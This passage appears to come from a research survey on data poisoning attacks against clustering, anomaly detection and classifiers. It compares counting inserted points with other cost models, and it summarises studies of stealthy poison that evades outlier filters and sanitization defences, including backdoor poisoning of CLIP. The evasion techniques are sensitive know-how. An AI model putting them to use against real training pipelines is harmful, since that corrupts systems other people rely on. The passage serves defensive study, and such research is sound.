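*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers attackers who inject arbitrary points. Methods of this kind scale to larger models by overestimating what the attacker can do at each training step. These overestimates add up, and on the small datasets that Sosnin and colleagues used, existing methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy.

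### Guarantees without labels

All these results except the differential privacy bound are for supervised learners. The privacy bound doesn't depend on labels, so it also holds for a private clustering method or anomaly detector. Suya and colleagues' argument carries over to any unsupervised learner that actually minimises a total loss, as the average does. The clustering method k-means has such a loss, the sum of the squared distances from each point to the nearest of k centres. But k-means programs often return a good solution that isn't the best one, and then the argument doesn't hold.

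No useful guarantee is possible for k-means if the attacker may insert points at any distance. As Hennig explains, a single point far enough away forms one of the k clusters by itself, so two real clusters have to merge.

Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013), in *Clustering Oligarchies*, therefore assume that no two points can be more than a distance of 1 apart. They measure damage as the share of pairs of clean points that the attack separates or brings together. For k-means solved exactly, they prove that this share is at most

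(8/α²) × [1 + 4m/(ns²)] + 2kβ².

Here s is the largest distance between two points in the same cluster, β is the largest cluster's share of the clean data, and points in different clusters are more than α times as far apart as points in the same cluster.

Suppose there are ten malware families of 1,000 files each. Files in the same family are at most 0.05 apart, and files in different families are more than 0.5 apart, so α is 10. Merging all ten families would change 90% of the pairs and, by this formula, require at least 49 inserted files. Merging two families would change only 2% of the pairs. The formula gives no minimum for that merge, because it allows 28% of the pairs to change even when m is 0.

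Methods that repeatedly merge the closest clusters have no comparable protection. If the analyst fixes the number of clusters at ten, nine inserted points can force all the original data into one cluster. The attacker only needs to be able to place these points farther from one another, and from the original data, than the original data are wide.

*Clustering Stable Instances of Euclidean k-means* (2017) gives a much stronger guarantee for a purpose-built method. The method links points that are closer than a distance r, removes points with fewer than t links, and builds the clusters around the k largest connected groups that remain. Some choice of r and t recovers the real clusters if they are far enough apart and the attacker adds fewer points than the smallest cluster contains.

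With families of 1,000 files, that would mean tolerating 999 inserted files, but the defender has to find suitable values of r and t. The size of the smallest cluster caps the breakdown point, and it also limits the method in *A provable initialization and robust clustering method for general mixture models* (2024).

No certificate from 2025 or 2026 appears to protect clustering or anomaly detection specifically against inserted points. *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* (2025) addresses a similar question for clustering, but it moves existing points and reports a numerical test instead of a proof. In the test, shifting 5 of 100 flower measurements by the same amount left the clusters unchanged for any shift between −1.15 and 4.30.

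*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tests anomaly detectors after adding attack samples to their training data. Such a test does not give a lower bound on the number of points an attacker needs. It also uses clean data to set the alarm threshold, and an attacker who could tamper with those data too might need fewer points.

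## Are fewer inserted points harder to detect?

Fewer inserted points are harder to detect only if each one looks no more unusual than it would in a larger attack. Usually each one looks more unusual, because an attacker with fewer points must make each one more extreme. In that case, the smallest attack is the easiest for an outlier filter to catch, although a defender who monitors only the volume of data would miss it.

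### Number against position

Suppose a detector learns from 1,000 clean values that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker wants to move the mean to 0.1. If every inserted point has the value v, the attacker needs

m ≥ 100 / (v − 0.1).

| Value of each inserted point | Points needed | Growth of the dataset | Clean values at least this far from 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
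| 1 | 112 | 11.2% | 317 |
| 3 | 35 | 3.5% | about 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1% | none |

The 11 points are obvious outliers. A filter that discards every value farther than 4 from 0 removes all of them and only about one in 16,000 clean values.

The 35 points pass that filter, but they fall in a region that is normally almost empty. A defender who counts the values above 2.75 expects about 3 and finds 38. A stricter filter that discards everything from 3 outwards would remove the inserted points and only about 3 clean values.

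Each of the 112 points looks ordinary, and to remove them, the same kind of filter would have to discard 317 clean values, nearly a third of the data. But if the number of values normally varies by about 32, then 112 extra values stand out, while 11 don't. If all 112 are exactly 1, they also form a spike at that value. The attacker can avoid the spike by scattering them around 1, which moves the mean just as far because only the average of the inserted points matters here.

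The attack that inserts the fewest points is therefore the easiest of the three to detect with an outlier filter and the hardest to detect with an alarm on volume. Checking the mean against trusted data works equally well for all three. If the defender knows from that data that the mean should be 0, a mean of 0.1 is about three times the typical sampling error, however many points caused it.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves that a poisoned item can't be exchangeable with clean data, meaning that shuffling it in among clean items would change the statistics of the sequence. A defender who holds some clean data can therefore test for poison. Nobody yet knows how much clean data the test needs, and a defender with very little may be unable to use the test.

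The trade-off between the number of points and their position also appears in malware data. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) tested altered malware samples that entered the training data labeled "harmless". When the attacker only added two entries to a program's list of imported functions, the samples made up 2.85% of the data, and the detector trained on that data caught 86% of malware. In two other versions, the attacker added sections to the file, with or without the extra imports. Those samples made up between 5% and 6% of the data, but the detector still caught 93%.

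The smallest share therefore did the most damage. However, a filter made of several classifiers easily detected the samples with extra imports. It removed 95.6% of the heavily altered samples, but also 15.5% of the clean data.

### A price on outlying points

An attacker who wants to evade outlier filters can account for them in the attack's objective. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) builds on an existing attack on LASSO, a method that fits a linear model and drops the features that contribute least. That attack moves an inserted point in the direction that most increases the model's loss until the point reaches a boundary, which the attacker sets more or less arbitrarily.

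They mixed two such points with 40 real ones from each of three datasets, covering spam, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. Three of the four outlier detectors they tried gave the inserted points the highest scores on every dataset.

Their replacement objective is to maximise

W − φΛ(x),

where W is the damage, Λ(x) measures how outlying the inserted point x is, and φ sets how much the attacker cares. This is the weighted form of the attacker's problem with a different cost. The attacker pays for a point's position instead of for the number of points.

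They tried two versions of Λ. The first is in effect a hard limit, since it is zero while the inserted point lies within a chosen distance of its nearest neighbour and infinite beyond that. The second grows with the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. They left the second out of their experiments because the identity of the k-th neighbour changes abruptly as the point moves, which often left the search stuck at a poor solution. With the hard limit set to 1, in most cases the inserted points no longer had the highest outlier scores.

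Frederickson and colleagues then measured the trade-off on artificial data, with one inserted point among 50 clean ones. Without a filter, that point reduced the classifier's average accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. The table gives the accuracy when the defender discards any new point that is too far from its nearest neighbour.

| Defender's distance limit | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.1% |
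| 3 | 94.2% |
| 5 | 93.9% |
| No filter | 87.8% |

The filter removes any point beyond the limit, but it doesn't stop the attack altogether, because the attacker can place the point just inside the limit. On the three real datasets, moving the point farther out generally raised both the damage and the outlier score.

Every attack in this table inserts one point, so a cost model based on the number of inserted points assigns the same cost to the point that lowers accuracy by eight percentage points, the point that lowers it by two, and a point that the filter would have removed.

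Frederickson and colleagues recommend a sensitive filter for this dataset, but warn that it makes the classifier less able to adapt to real changes in the data, since new kinds of legitimate points also look like outliers. In their results, the strictest limit was hardly better than the loosest, so a defender here could have used a looser limit to avoid that problem and kept most of the protection.

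### Groups that look normal

A filter evaluates each point by comparing it with the rest of the data, which includes the other inserted points, so a larger attack can be harder to detect.

Suppose the defender in the first example discards any value whose fifth-nearest neighbour is more than 0.5 away. This filter removes a single point at 10 but keeps eleven points at 10, because each has ten neighbours at distance zero. The attacker needs at least six points at 10 to get past it. The filter would then keep the poison and discard the largest clean value, which is typically about 3.2, with its fifth-nearest neighbour about 0.7 away.

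Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built attacks on this idea. They considered five filters, which discard points that are

- far from the centre of their class
- far from it along the line that joins the two class centres
- badly fitted by a model trained on all the data
- outside the few directions in which the data mostly vary
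- far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

Grouping the poisoned points helps the attacker evade the last three filters. A model tends to fit a group of similar points better than a lone one, so points in a group have low loss. A group can also pull one of the main directions of variation towards itself. The two filters based on class centres are harder to evade this way, because a small share of poison barely moves the centres. The attacker has to place points within those filters' limits.

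Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker can bunch points together without needing more of them for two common classifiers, logistic regression and the two-class support vector machine. If an attacker can produce a model with a given number of points, they can produce the same model with that many points or fewer, all placed at just two locations, one for each class. The reason is similar to the one in the example of the mean, where replacing scattered values with copies of their average leaves the mean unchanged.

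The proof assumes that the region the filter allows is convex and fixed. In practice the defender computes the filter from the poisoned data, so the region moves. Koh and colleagues argue that it tends to move in the attacker's favour. The proof also allows fractional copies of a point, which an attacker has to round to whole numbers.

Koh and colleagues let the attacker add points equal to 3% of the clean data, and each filter discarded 5% of each class. They ran the filters one at a time and judged an attack by its result against whichever filter worked best.

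| Data | Inserted points | Error before | Error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enron emails (spam) | about 124 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews | 750 | 12% | 29% |

Steinhardt and colleagues' attack had reached 23% with the same number of reviews, though against a somewhat different defence. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the filters.

These results are a problem for any cost model that uses the count alone. The count is 124 emails whether the filter removes all of them or none. In such a model, each further point also adds to the risk of detection, but a few more points in the same place can hide the others.

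The attack has several limits. It had almost no effect on the images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and on photos of dogs and fish it raised the error only from 1% to 8%. The attacker knows the clean data, the training procedure and even the test set, and the classifiers are linear. The filters are automatic, and a person reading the 124 emails might well notice that they make no sense, since the attack chooses word counts and not sentences. A defender could discard exact duplicates, but the attacker can evade this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

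Poisoned items also group together when they make up a large share of the data, even if the attacker does nothing to group them. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) studied poisoned image-caption pairs that teach a model to react to a hidden trigger. It tested detectors that compare each item with its nearest neighbours, and measured them by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned item higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

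At a poisoned share of 10%, one of the detectors had an AUC of 0.0. It rated every poisoned item as less suspicious than every clean one, because the poisoned items' nearest neighbours were other poisoned items. At lower shares, poisoned items tended to get higher suspicion scores. Comparing each item with more neighbours restored detection, but the defender has to know to do this. According to the paper, shares above 5% are very unlikely in datasets collected from the web.

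Other evidence fits the exposure argument. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for similar data that estimates how much to remove. When one attack poisoned 20% of the data, the filter removed 20.07%, including every poisoned item, and the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 4%. But its rules can miss small sets of poisoned items. With other attacks, however, the filter also underestimated large sets or removed a lot of clean data along with them.

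*TraceGuard* also compared its filter with one that knew exactly how many items to remove. When half the data were poisoned, both filters removed half the data. *TraceGuard*'s filter found 92% of the poisoned items, while the other found 51%, about as many as random removal would find. A defender who knows the number of inserted points still has to identify them.

### Damage and risk as two objectives

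*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* builds the trade-off into the attacker's objective. Regression predicts a number, such as a house price, instead of a class. The attacker maximises

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk,

where damage is the model's average squared error on a validation set and α, between 0 and 1, is the attacker's appetite for risk. At α = 1 the attacker ignores detection, and at α = 0.1 avoiding it matters most.

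To compute the risk, the attacker fits a line to the clean data and finds σ, the typical distance of a clean point from that line. They then shift the line up by σ and down by σ, measure the squared error of the inserted points from each shifted line, and multiply the two errors. For a single point at a vertical distance r from the original line, the result is proportional to

(r² − σ²)².

This is zero when r equals σ, so a point is safest when it is as far from the line as a typical clean point. Penalising distance from the line directly would pull the points onto the line, where they do little harm.

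The same formula works for the example of the mean, with 0 in place of the line and σ = 1. It gives a risk of 0 for a point at 1, 64 for a point at 3 and 9,801 for a point at 10. By this measure, the attack with 112 points has a risk of 0.

That is because, unlike a simple count, the measure depends on where the points are and not on how many there are. The study assumes that the defender sets the filter using clean data, so the risk doesn't rise as the attacker inserts more points. An attacker guided by this measure would not consider the volume alarm that exposes the 112 points. The measure fits the study's compromised sensors, but it would be much less suitable for an attacker who has to create a new account for each point.

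Damage and risk are also measured in different units, so one can far outweigh the other if the attacker adds them together. In the study's illustration, the points jumped from extreme outliers at α = 1 to ordinary-looking points at α = 0.6. Dividing each quantity by a reference value before adding them prevents this. A value of α therefore means little unless the analyst also says how the two quantities were scaled.

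The study tested the attack on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. The three main defences were TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model to the points with the smallest errors; Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight; and SEVER, which removes points that have an unusual influence on the model.

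The attacks that ignored detection did the most damage when there was no defence, but the stealthy attacks often did better against a defence than the defender might expect. At α = 0.1, most of the defences made the model worse than having no defence. In one illustration, TRIM discarded several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones. TRIM removes points with large errors, and once enough poison has shifted the line, those can be the genuine ones.

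Several defences worked well when the poisoned share was low (below about 15% for attacks that ignored detection) but failed as the share grew. The study's own defence, BayesClean, discards points outside the model's uncertainty range, which widens when the data contain conflicting points. BayesClean doesn't require the defender to guess the poisoned share in advance, and it did better than most of the other defences when that share was above roughly 20% to 30%.

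For these defences, many milder points were harder to remove than a few extreme ones. This contradicts the usual reason for inserting as few points as possible, at least for an attacker who can poison a fifth of the data.

A study of robot control separates the effect of the points' position from the effect of their number more cleanly, because the attacker modifies existing points instead of inserting new ones, so the number stays the same. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) attacks world models, which predict what will happen after each action so that a robot can plan ahead. Each point records a situation, an action and the situation that followed. The attacker changes only the situation that followed, in at most 10% of 5,000 points.

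The attacker's objective again includes a stealth term, which keeps each change about as large as the model's ordinary prediction errors. The weight in the table applies to this term, so a high value means a cautious attacker, the opposite of α above. The detector adds up prediction errors along a sequence of records and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. The table shows the detector's results on a task in which a simulated arm pushes an object.

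| Attack | Weight on stealth | AUC | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% |
| Main stealth setting | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% |

The detector does fairly well against the aggressive attack but no better than guessing against the stealthy one. On a simulated humanoid walking task, its AUC at the stealth setting was 0.520. Both attacks can modify up to 500 records, so the difference comes from the size of the changes.

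Stealthier attacks generally did less harm because they made smaller changes. At the main stealth setting, the arm's average score on the pushing task fell by about 8%. The detector that Hu and colleagues tested was not designed for this attack, and they acknowledge that a stronger one might still catch it.

### Choosing the filter's strength

So far the attacker has responded to a filter the defender picked, but the defender can also respond to the attacker. If all the inserted points lie just inside the filter's limit, tightening the filter slightly removes every one of them. The attacker then moves the points further in, and the defender tightens the filter again. Eventually the filter discards so much clean data that the defender would rather relax it, and the attacker can move the points back out.

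In a small game using the 1,000 clean values from earlier, the defender can discard everything farther from 0 than 3, or everything farther than 2. The stricter filter discards about 43 more clean values, a loss the defender values at 0.5. The attacker has a fixed number of points and places them all just inside 3 or just inside 2. If they survive the filter, they do damage of 3 or 2 respectively. The table shows the defender's total loss.

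| | Points just inside 3 | Points just inside 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter at 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Filter at 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

No pair of choices is stable. If the filter is at 3, the attacker places the points just inside 3, and the defender wants to move the filter to 2. The attacker then moves the points to just inside 2, and the defender wants to move the filter back.

A defender who has to announce a fixed filter should set it at 2, for a loss of 2.5. Setting the filter randomly, at 3 with probability 2/3 and at 2 with probability 1/3, lowers the expected loss to about 2.17 wherever the attacker places the points. This works only if the attacker can't find out which filter the defender has drawn.

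In *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ou and Samavi (2019) analyse the general version, in which the defender can choose any distance and the attacker can spread a fixed number of points over several distances. They argue that a stable pair with a fixed filter exists only in very rare cases, while a stable pair with randomised choices always exists. In a randomised stable pair, the attacker's expected gain from a point, which is the damage it does multiplied by its chance of surviving, must be the same at every distance where the defender might set the filter. In the small game, a point just inside 3 does damage of 3 and survives two times out of three, and a point just inside 2 does damage of 2 and always survives, so the expected gain is 2 in both cases.

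They tested this on a spam dataset with 3,220 training emails, assuming that the attacker could manipulate 20% of the training data.

| Share of data that each filter removes | Probability of each | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.8% or 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
| 5.8%, 9.4% or 16.3% | one third each | 86.1% |

Both strategies were more accurate than any fixed filter they tried, and using more than three filters made little difference.

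The exact probabilities are less reliable than the general idea. Under the condition of equal gains, the first row implies that a point just inside the loosest filter does about twice as much damage as one just inside the strictest. The second row implies three times as much, although the strictest filter is almost the same in both rows. Ou and Samavi had to estimate the damage at each distance from tests with fixed filters, which they list as a limitation. A real defender would also need to estimate how many points the attacker controls.

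This result is useful for the cost model because it gives each point a probability of detection that depends on its position. The analyst had to assume those probabilities in the exposure formula, but here they follow from what the defender stands to lose. The number of points still matters, but only as a limit, which the attacker always reaches.

When data arrive in rounds, the attacker and defender can learn from each other's earlier moves. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) considers a defender who discards the most extreme values in each round and an attacker who can see the last cut-off. In one method, the defender uses a lenient cut-off as long as the data look good enough, and switches permanently to a strict one if they don't. In another, the next cut-off moves in proportion to how extreme the last round's poison was.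 Both methods are meant to give the attacker a reason to keep the poison moderate.

They tested these on a support vector machine, with an attack ratio of 0.4.

| Defence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Clean data, no attack | 96.8% |
| No filter | 95.5% |
| Fixed filter, attacker just inside it | 94.9% |
| Lenient until the data look bad | 96.1% |
| Proportional response | 95.6% to 95.7% |

A fixed filter that the attacker knew about was worse than no filter, because it discarded clean data and left the poison in place. The differences are small, though. In these tests, both sides followed rules that Fu and colleagues had set, and a real attacker may not be patient enough to cooperate for the sake of later rounds.

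They also tested k-means clustering. When poison made up at most 1% of the data, the cluster centres were closest to the true ones without any filtering, because every filter did more harm by removing clean data than good by removing poison. This gives an attacker a different reason to insert few points. A defender who expects very little poison may sensibly decide not to filter, and then even extreme points get through.

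### The case for keeping the count

Every detection term described here depends on a guess about the defence. Frederickson and colleagues say that Λ should ideally match the defender's outlier detector, but that knowing precisely which methods a defender uses is "very difficult or impossible" in practice. The attacker therefore has to optimise against a substitute detector, as does an analyst trying to predict the attack. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* notes that researchers don't agree on how to define detection risk.

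A wrong guess about how the defender trains the classifier can change the result a lot. Koh and colleagues tested their attacks on defenders who used a different loss function than the attacker expected, or who unexpectedly trained with a single quick pass through the data. The attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the filter that discards badly fitted points prevented much of the damage. An analyst who had put the wrong training method into the detection term would have thought the points were safe from that filter.

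Counting the inserted points requires no such guess, and anyone can check the count. When the count is wrong, it tends to be too low, which is the safer error for a defender. An attacker whose points must look normal has fewer options, and so needs at least as many points as one who doesn't have to hide. In the example of the mean, 11 points are enough when values can go up to 10, and no attack that also has to look normal can succeed with fewer.

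This argument fails when the defence helps the attacker. Some filters in the regression study left the model worse than it was with no filter, so an attacker facing them might need fewer points than one facing an unprotected model. The lower limit can also be too low to be of much use. If the defender runs even a crude outlier filter, the 11-point attack will never work, and planning around it may distract from the 35-point attack that would work.

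An analyst who works for the defender knows which filter is in use, so they can still use the number of inserted points and calculate the minimum for that filter. The minimum is 26 points if the defender discards values farther than 4 from 0, 35 if the limit is 3, and 51 if it is 2. (At 2, the filter also removes about 46 clean values, which makes the attack slightly easier.) The analyst still has to guess at checks that nobody has written down, such as an employee happening to look at a chart of daily totals.

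## What other costs have been proposed for attacks on clustering?

Besides counting inserted points, researchers have proposed measuring the cost of an attack on clustering by how far the attacker moves a point, how much of an outlier it becomes, how many of its features change and by how much, and how much the attacker alters a data stream over time. These costs favour very different attacks. None of the studies that proposed them tested the attack against a working detector.

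### Detection without labels

In supervised learning, a reviewer can open a file labelled "harmless", see that it is ransomware and conclude that the label is wrong. Data for clustering have no labels to check, so the defender has to judge a point by where it lies or what it looks like.

Damage to a clustering is also harder to notice. Crussell and Kegelmeyer pointed out that an analyst who doesn't know what the clusters should look like may not notice that some have merged. The analyst would have a better chance if they had clustered much of the same data the week before and compared the results.

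Changes to the clustering can reveal an attack, so the attacker has a reason to leave the grouping of other points alone. In supervised learning, an integrity attack usually disguises something malicious as legitimate, but clustering has no malicious and legitimate classes. Biggio and colleagues therefore define an integrity attack on clustering as one that changes how the algorithm groups particular samples while limiting changes to the original clusters. Under this definition, a change to the clustering can be the attacker's goal or a sign of the attack, depending on which points it affects.

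Inserted points can also show up in the clustering result, because the algorithm must assign each one to a cluster. A point far from all the others becomes a new cluster, as the random points did in Biggio and colleagues' malware experiment. An attacker who changes existing points adds none, so an alarm based on the number of new points would not go off, and a cost model that counts insertions would give the attack a cost of zero.

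### How the choice of cost changes the attack

Suppose an attacker wants to change some of 1,000 values so that their mean rises by 0.1. The changes have to add up to 100, but the attacker can divide that total among the values in any way. The table gives the cost of four such attacks under four measures.

| Attack | Points changed | Largest change | Points changed × largest change | Sum of squared changes |
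| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 value raised by 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 values raised by 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 values raised by 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| All 1,000 values raised by 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

If the cost is the number of changed points, an attacker would make one enormous change, but if it is the size of the largest change or the sum of the squared changes, the attacker would change every value slightly. Multiplying the number of changes by the size of the largest one gives all four attacks the same cost.

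The cost model determines which attack an analyst will find when searching for the one with the lowest cost. An analyst who counts changed points would prepare for a single extreme value, while one who adds up squared changes would prepare for a slight shift in the whole dataset.

### A limit on how far each sample moves

Biggio and colleagues call their second kind of attack obfuscation. The attacker already has a set of samples, such as new malware, and wants the clustering algorithm to put them in an existing cluster. The number of samples is fixed, so the model limits how much the attacker can alter them. If a_i is the original version of sample i and a_i′ is the altered one, the attacker must satisfy

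max ‖a_i − a_i′‖ ≤ d_max,

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance and the maximum is over all the attacker's samples.

They justify the limit by the need to keep malware working, since a program altered too much may no longer do what the attacker wants. Avoiding detection is at most a secondary reason. The limit therefore describes what the attacker can do, like a limit on access.

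They tested the attack on single-linkage clustering, using 330 images each of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6. The attacker had 100 images of the digit 3 and wanted to hide them among the 6s. Each altered 3 moved in a straight line towards the nearest 6 and stopped when it reached the 6 or the limit. As in their other experiments, the clustering algorithm had an unrealistic advantage because it always chose the number of clusters that best kept the 3s separate.

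The attack succeeded when d_max was between about 3 and 4. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in these images, so a distance of 3 is the same as turning 9 black pixels white, or changing all 784 pixels by about 0.11. Biggio and colleagues' example of an altered image still looks much like the digit 3 at this distance.

At distances above 4, some of the 3s separated from the 6s again. At smaller distances, a few altered images had lain between the two groups and connected them. When these images moved closer to the 6s, they no longer connected the remaining 3s. This shows that moving every sample as far as the limit allows is a poor strategy. A looser limit doesn't make the best attack weaker, since an attacker who may move samples by 5 can still move them by 3.

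Biggio and colleagues suggest that a smarter attacker might alter only a few of the 3s, just enough to build the bridge. Under their formula, the cost would not change, because the largest move would be the same. If the cost were the total distance moved, altering 5 images instead of 100 would reduce it by a factor of about 20.

### One altered point that must not be an outlier

In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) allow the attacker to alter only one point. The attacker wants this to make other, unaltered points change clusters. They call these points spill-over samples.

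For example, suppose k-means has produced two clusters of eleven files each. The first has an average score of 0 and includes one file at 4.8 and one at 4.9. The second has an average of 10. The boundary is halfway between the averages, at 5. The attacker changes the file at 4.9 so that it scores 10.

The first cluster has lost its highest score, so its average falls to −0.49 and the boundary moves to about 4.76. The file at 4.8 is now on the other side, although nobody has changed it. Once that file switches clusters, the averages shift again and the boundary falls to about 4.26, which could cause more files to switch.

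The altered file has a score of exactly 10, the average of its new cluster, so an outlier filter would not remove it. Chhabra and colleagues use the same move to prove that such attacks can exist against k-means. The proof doesn't guarantee a spill-over in every dataset, because another point has to be close enough to the boundary.

In their experiments, the attacker picks the point in one cluster that lies closest to the centre of the other, then searches for the change that alters the clustering most. Each feature may change only by a set amount. They choose these limits with a score called Mahalanobis depth, which is

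1 / (1 + s²),

where s is the distance from the mean, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction. For a single feature, s is the number of standard deviations. A point at the mean has a depth of 1, a point one standard deviation away has 0.5, and a point three away has 0.1.

This score has to be adapted for clustered data, because the overall mean of two well-separated clusters lies in the empty space between them, and the formula would rate a point there as perfectly typical. Chhabra and colleagues therefore calculate the depth for each cluster separately and add the results. When there are many features, they do this for each feature and keep the lowest result. The altered point must score higher than at least 10% of the dataset.

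The table shows how many points switched clusters, including the altered one. The last column gives the share of the dataset that is more outlying than the altered point, meaning it has a lower depth. Ward's method repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the total squared distance of points from their cluster centres.

| Data | Method | Points | Points that switched | More outlying than the altered point |
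| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small digit images, 4 and 1 | Ward | 363 | 24 | 10% |
| Small digit images, 9 and 8 | Ward | 354 | 21 | 28.5% |
| Larger digit images, 4 and 1 | Ward | 400 | 11 | 49% |
| Larger digit images, 3 and 2 | Ward | 400 | 2 | 82.8% |
| Wheat seeds | k-means | 140 | 2 | 28% |
| Hand postures | k-means | 400 | 5 | 27% |

In the first row, one altered image made 23 others switch clusters. This probably happens because Ward's method merges whole groups, so every member of a small group switches when the group joins a different cluster. In the k-means tests, one altered point made only one to four others switch.

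The outlier limit greatly restricts what one point can do. In the example of the mean, with 1,000 values that follow a bell curve, an attacker could raise the lowest value from about −3.2 to 1.6 without putting it among the most outlying 10%, but this would move the mean by only about 0.005. Spill-over attacks work with so little movement because a clustering, unlike a mean, can change abruptly when a point crosses a boundary.

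Chhabra and colleagues didn't run an outlier detector to test their claim that the altered images can't be detected as outliers. They only calculated the depth score that the attack was designed to satisfy. Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) repeated the attack in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* and found that some of the altered images had brightness values above the maximum their formats allow, which is 255 for the larger images and 16 for the smaller ones.

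A filter that checks for valid values would catch such images without removing any genuine ones. The depth score can miss them because some pixels are black in many images and white in many others. These pixels vary so much that a value slightly above the maximum is only mildly unusual.

However, the attack mostly survives this check. When Cinà and colleagues cut the values back to the valid range, the number of images that switched fell from 24 to 21 on the small images of 4s and 1s, and from 11 to 9 on the larger ones. The outlier constraint did not prevent out-of-range values, an obvious sign of tampering, but the attacker could have removed them with little loss of effect.

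The lowest depth on any single feature also doesn't measure whether a combination of values is unusual. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg are each fairly ordinary, but few people have both. A detector that checks features together might flag a point that passes this test.

### Number and size of changes

Cinà and colleagues let the attacker change many points at once. If X is the table of data, with a row for each point and a column for each feature, and E is the table of changes, the attacker minimises

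similarity of the old and new clusterings + λ × ‖E‖₀ × ‖E‖_∞.

Here ‖E‖₀, called effort, is the number of entries that the attacker changes, and ‖E‖_∞, called power, is the largest change to any entry. The attacker also faces firm limits on which points it may change and how much it may change any entry.

The penalty depends on the number of features changed, regardless of how many points they belong to. Changing 30 features of one file incurs the same penalty as changing one feature by the same amount in each of 30 files. These attacks would be quite different for a malware company, because changing 30 files might require 30 accounts, while changing one file requires only one.

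They compared their method with Chhabra and colleagues' on the same data, again changing only one point. They ran it once with the same limit on the size of each change and once with half that limit. They averaged the results for their own method over 20 runs.

| Data | Attack | Features changed | Largest change | Points that switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger digit images, 3 and 2 | Chhabra and colleagues' | 413 | 147 | 2 |
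| | Cinà and colleagues', same limit | 30 | 145 | 12 |
| | Cinà and colleagues', half the limit | 151 | 73 | 12 |
| Larger digit images, 4 and 1 | Chhabra and colleagues' | 152 | 160 | 11 |
| | Cinà and colleagues', same limit | 75 | 159 | 12 |
| | Cinà and colleagues', half the limit | 117 | 80 | 9 |

On the 3s and 2s, the attack by Cinà and colleagues switched six times as many images as the earlier attack while changing less than a tenth as many pixels. The earlier result of two images was therefore a poor guide to how robust the clustering was. But Cinà and colleagues don't report depth scores for their images, so the comparison doesn't show that their attack would get past an outlier filter.

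In Cinà and colleagues' attack on the 3s and 2s, one version changes 30 pixels by up to 145 and the other changes 151 pixels by up to 73. The penalty formula gives about 4,350 for the first and 11,000 for the second. Yet a reviewer might notice the first more easily, because it leaves a few bright specks rather than a faint haze over a larger area. Cinà and colleagues aim to make the changes hard for people to notice, but they didn't ask anyone to look for altered images.

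In the main experiments, the penalty weight λ is 1/(255 × the number of entries in the table), and no entry changes by more than 1. Taken at face value, these settings keep the penalty at or below 1/255, or about 0.004, while the similarity of the clusterings runs from about 0 to 1. The attacker would therefore change every entry by the maximum to reduce the similarity by just 0.005. The firm limits, rather than the penalty, keep the attack small.

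Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024), in *Sonic*, use a simpler penalty, λ‖E‖₀, where ‖E‖₀ is the number of changed features. They again set firm limits on the size of each change and on the share of points the attacker controls. They set λ to 0.1. If the formula used the raw count, an attack that changed more than ten features would score worse than no attack, so their program presumably rescales the count.

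In the journal version, from January 2026, Villani and colleagues also tested how the size of the changes trades off against the number of changed points. On a set of newsgroup posts, changing a few points a lot did about as much damage as changing many points a little. On two sets of images, one of the two limits, on size or on number, mattered much more than the other. But their explanation contradicts itself, because they identify the size limit as the more influential one and then conclude that an attacker does better to change more images less visibly. Their results show that the trade-off between number and size depends on the data, but not which matters more for images.

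### Changes added up over time

The attacks described so far alter a dataset that the attacker can see in full. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019), points arrive one at a time and the attacker can alter each one before the learner receives it. The attacker knows how the learner works and sees the points that have arrived, but not future points. This requires much more access than submitting files, because the attacker has to intercept everyone's data.

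One of the learners is soft k-means, a version of k-means that moves every cluster centre slightly towards each new point, with the nearest centres moving most. At each step t, the attacker pays

λ × (sum of squared distances from the centres to their targets) + ‖a_t − z_t‖²,

where z_t is the original point and a_t the altered one. The attacker wants to minimise the total over the whole attack, with the cost at step t multiplied by 0.99^t. A change at step 100 therefore costs only 37% as much as the same change at the start.

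Zhang and colleagues call the second term the price of the attack and don't connect it to a defender. The discount could represent detection risk, since 0.99^t is the chance of going undetected for t steps if each carries a 1% risk of discovery. But the attacker could not lower that risk by making smaller changes.

The simplest test draws data from two bell curves centred on −1 and 1. The learner's centres start at −2 and 2, and the attacker wants them at −3 and 3. The table gives the attacker's total cost over 500 points.

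| Attack | Total cost |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 3,643 |
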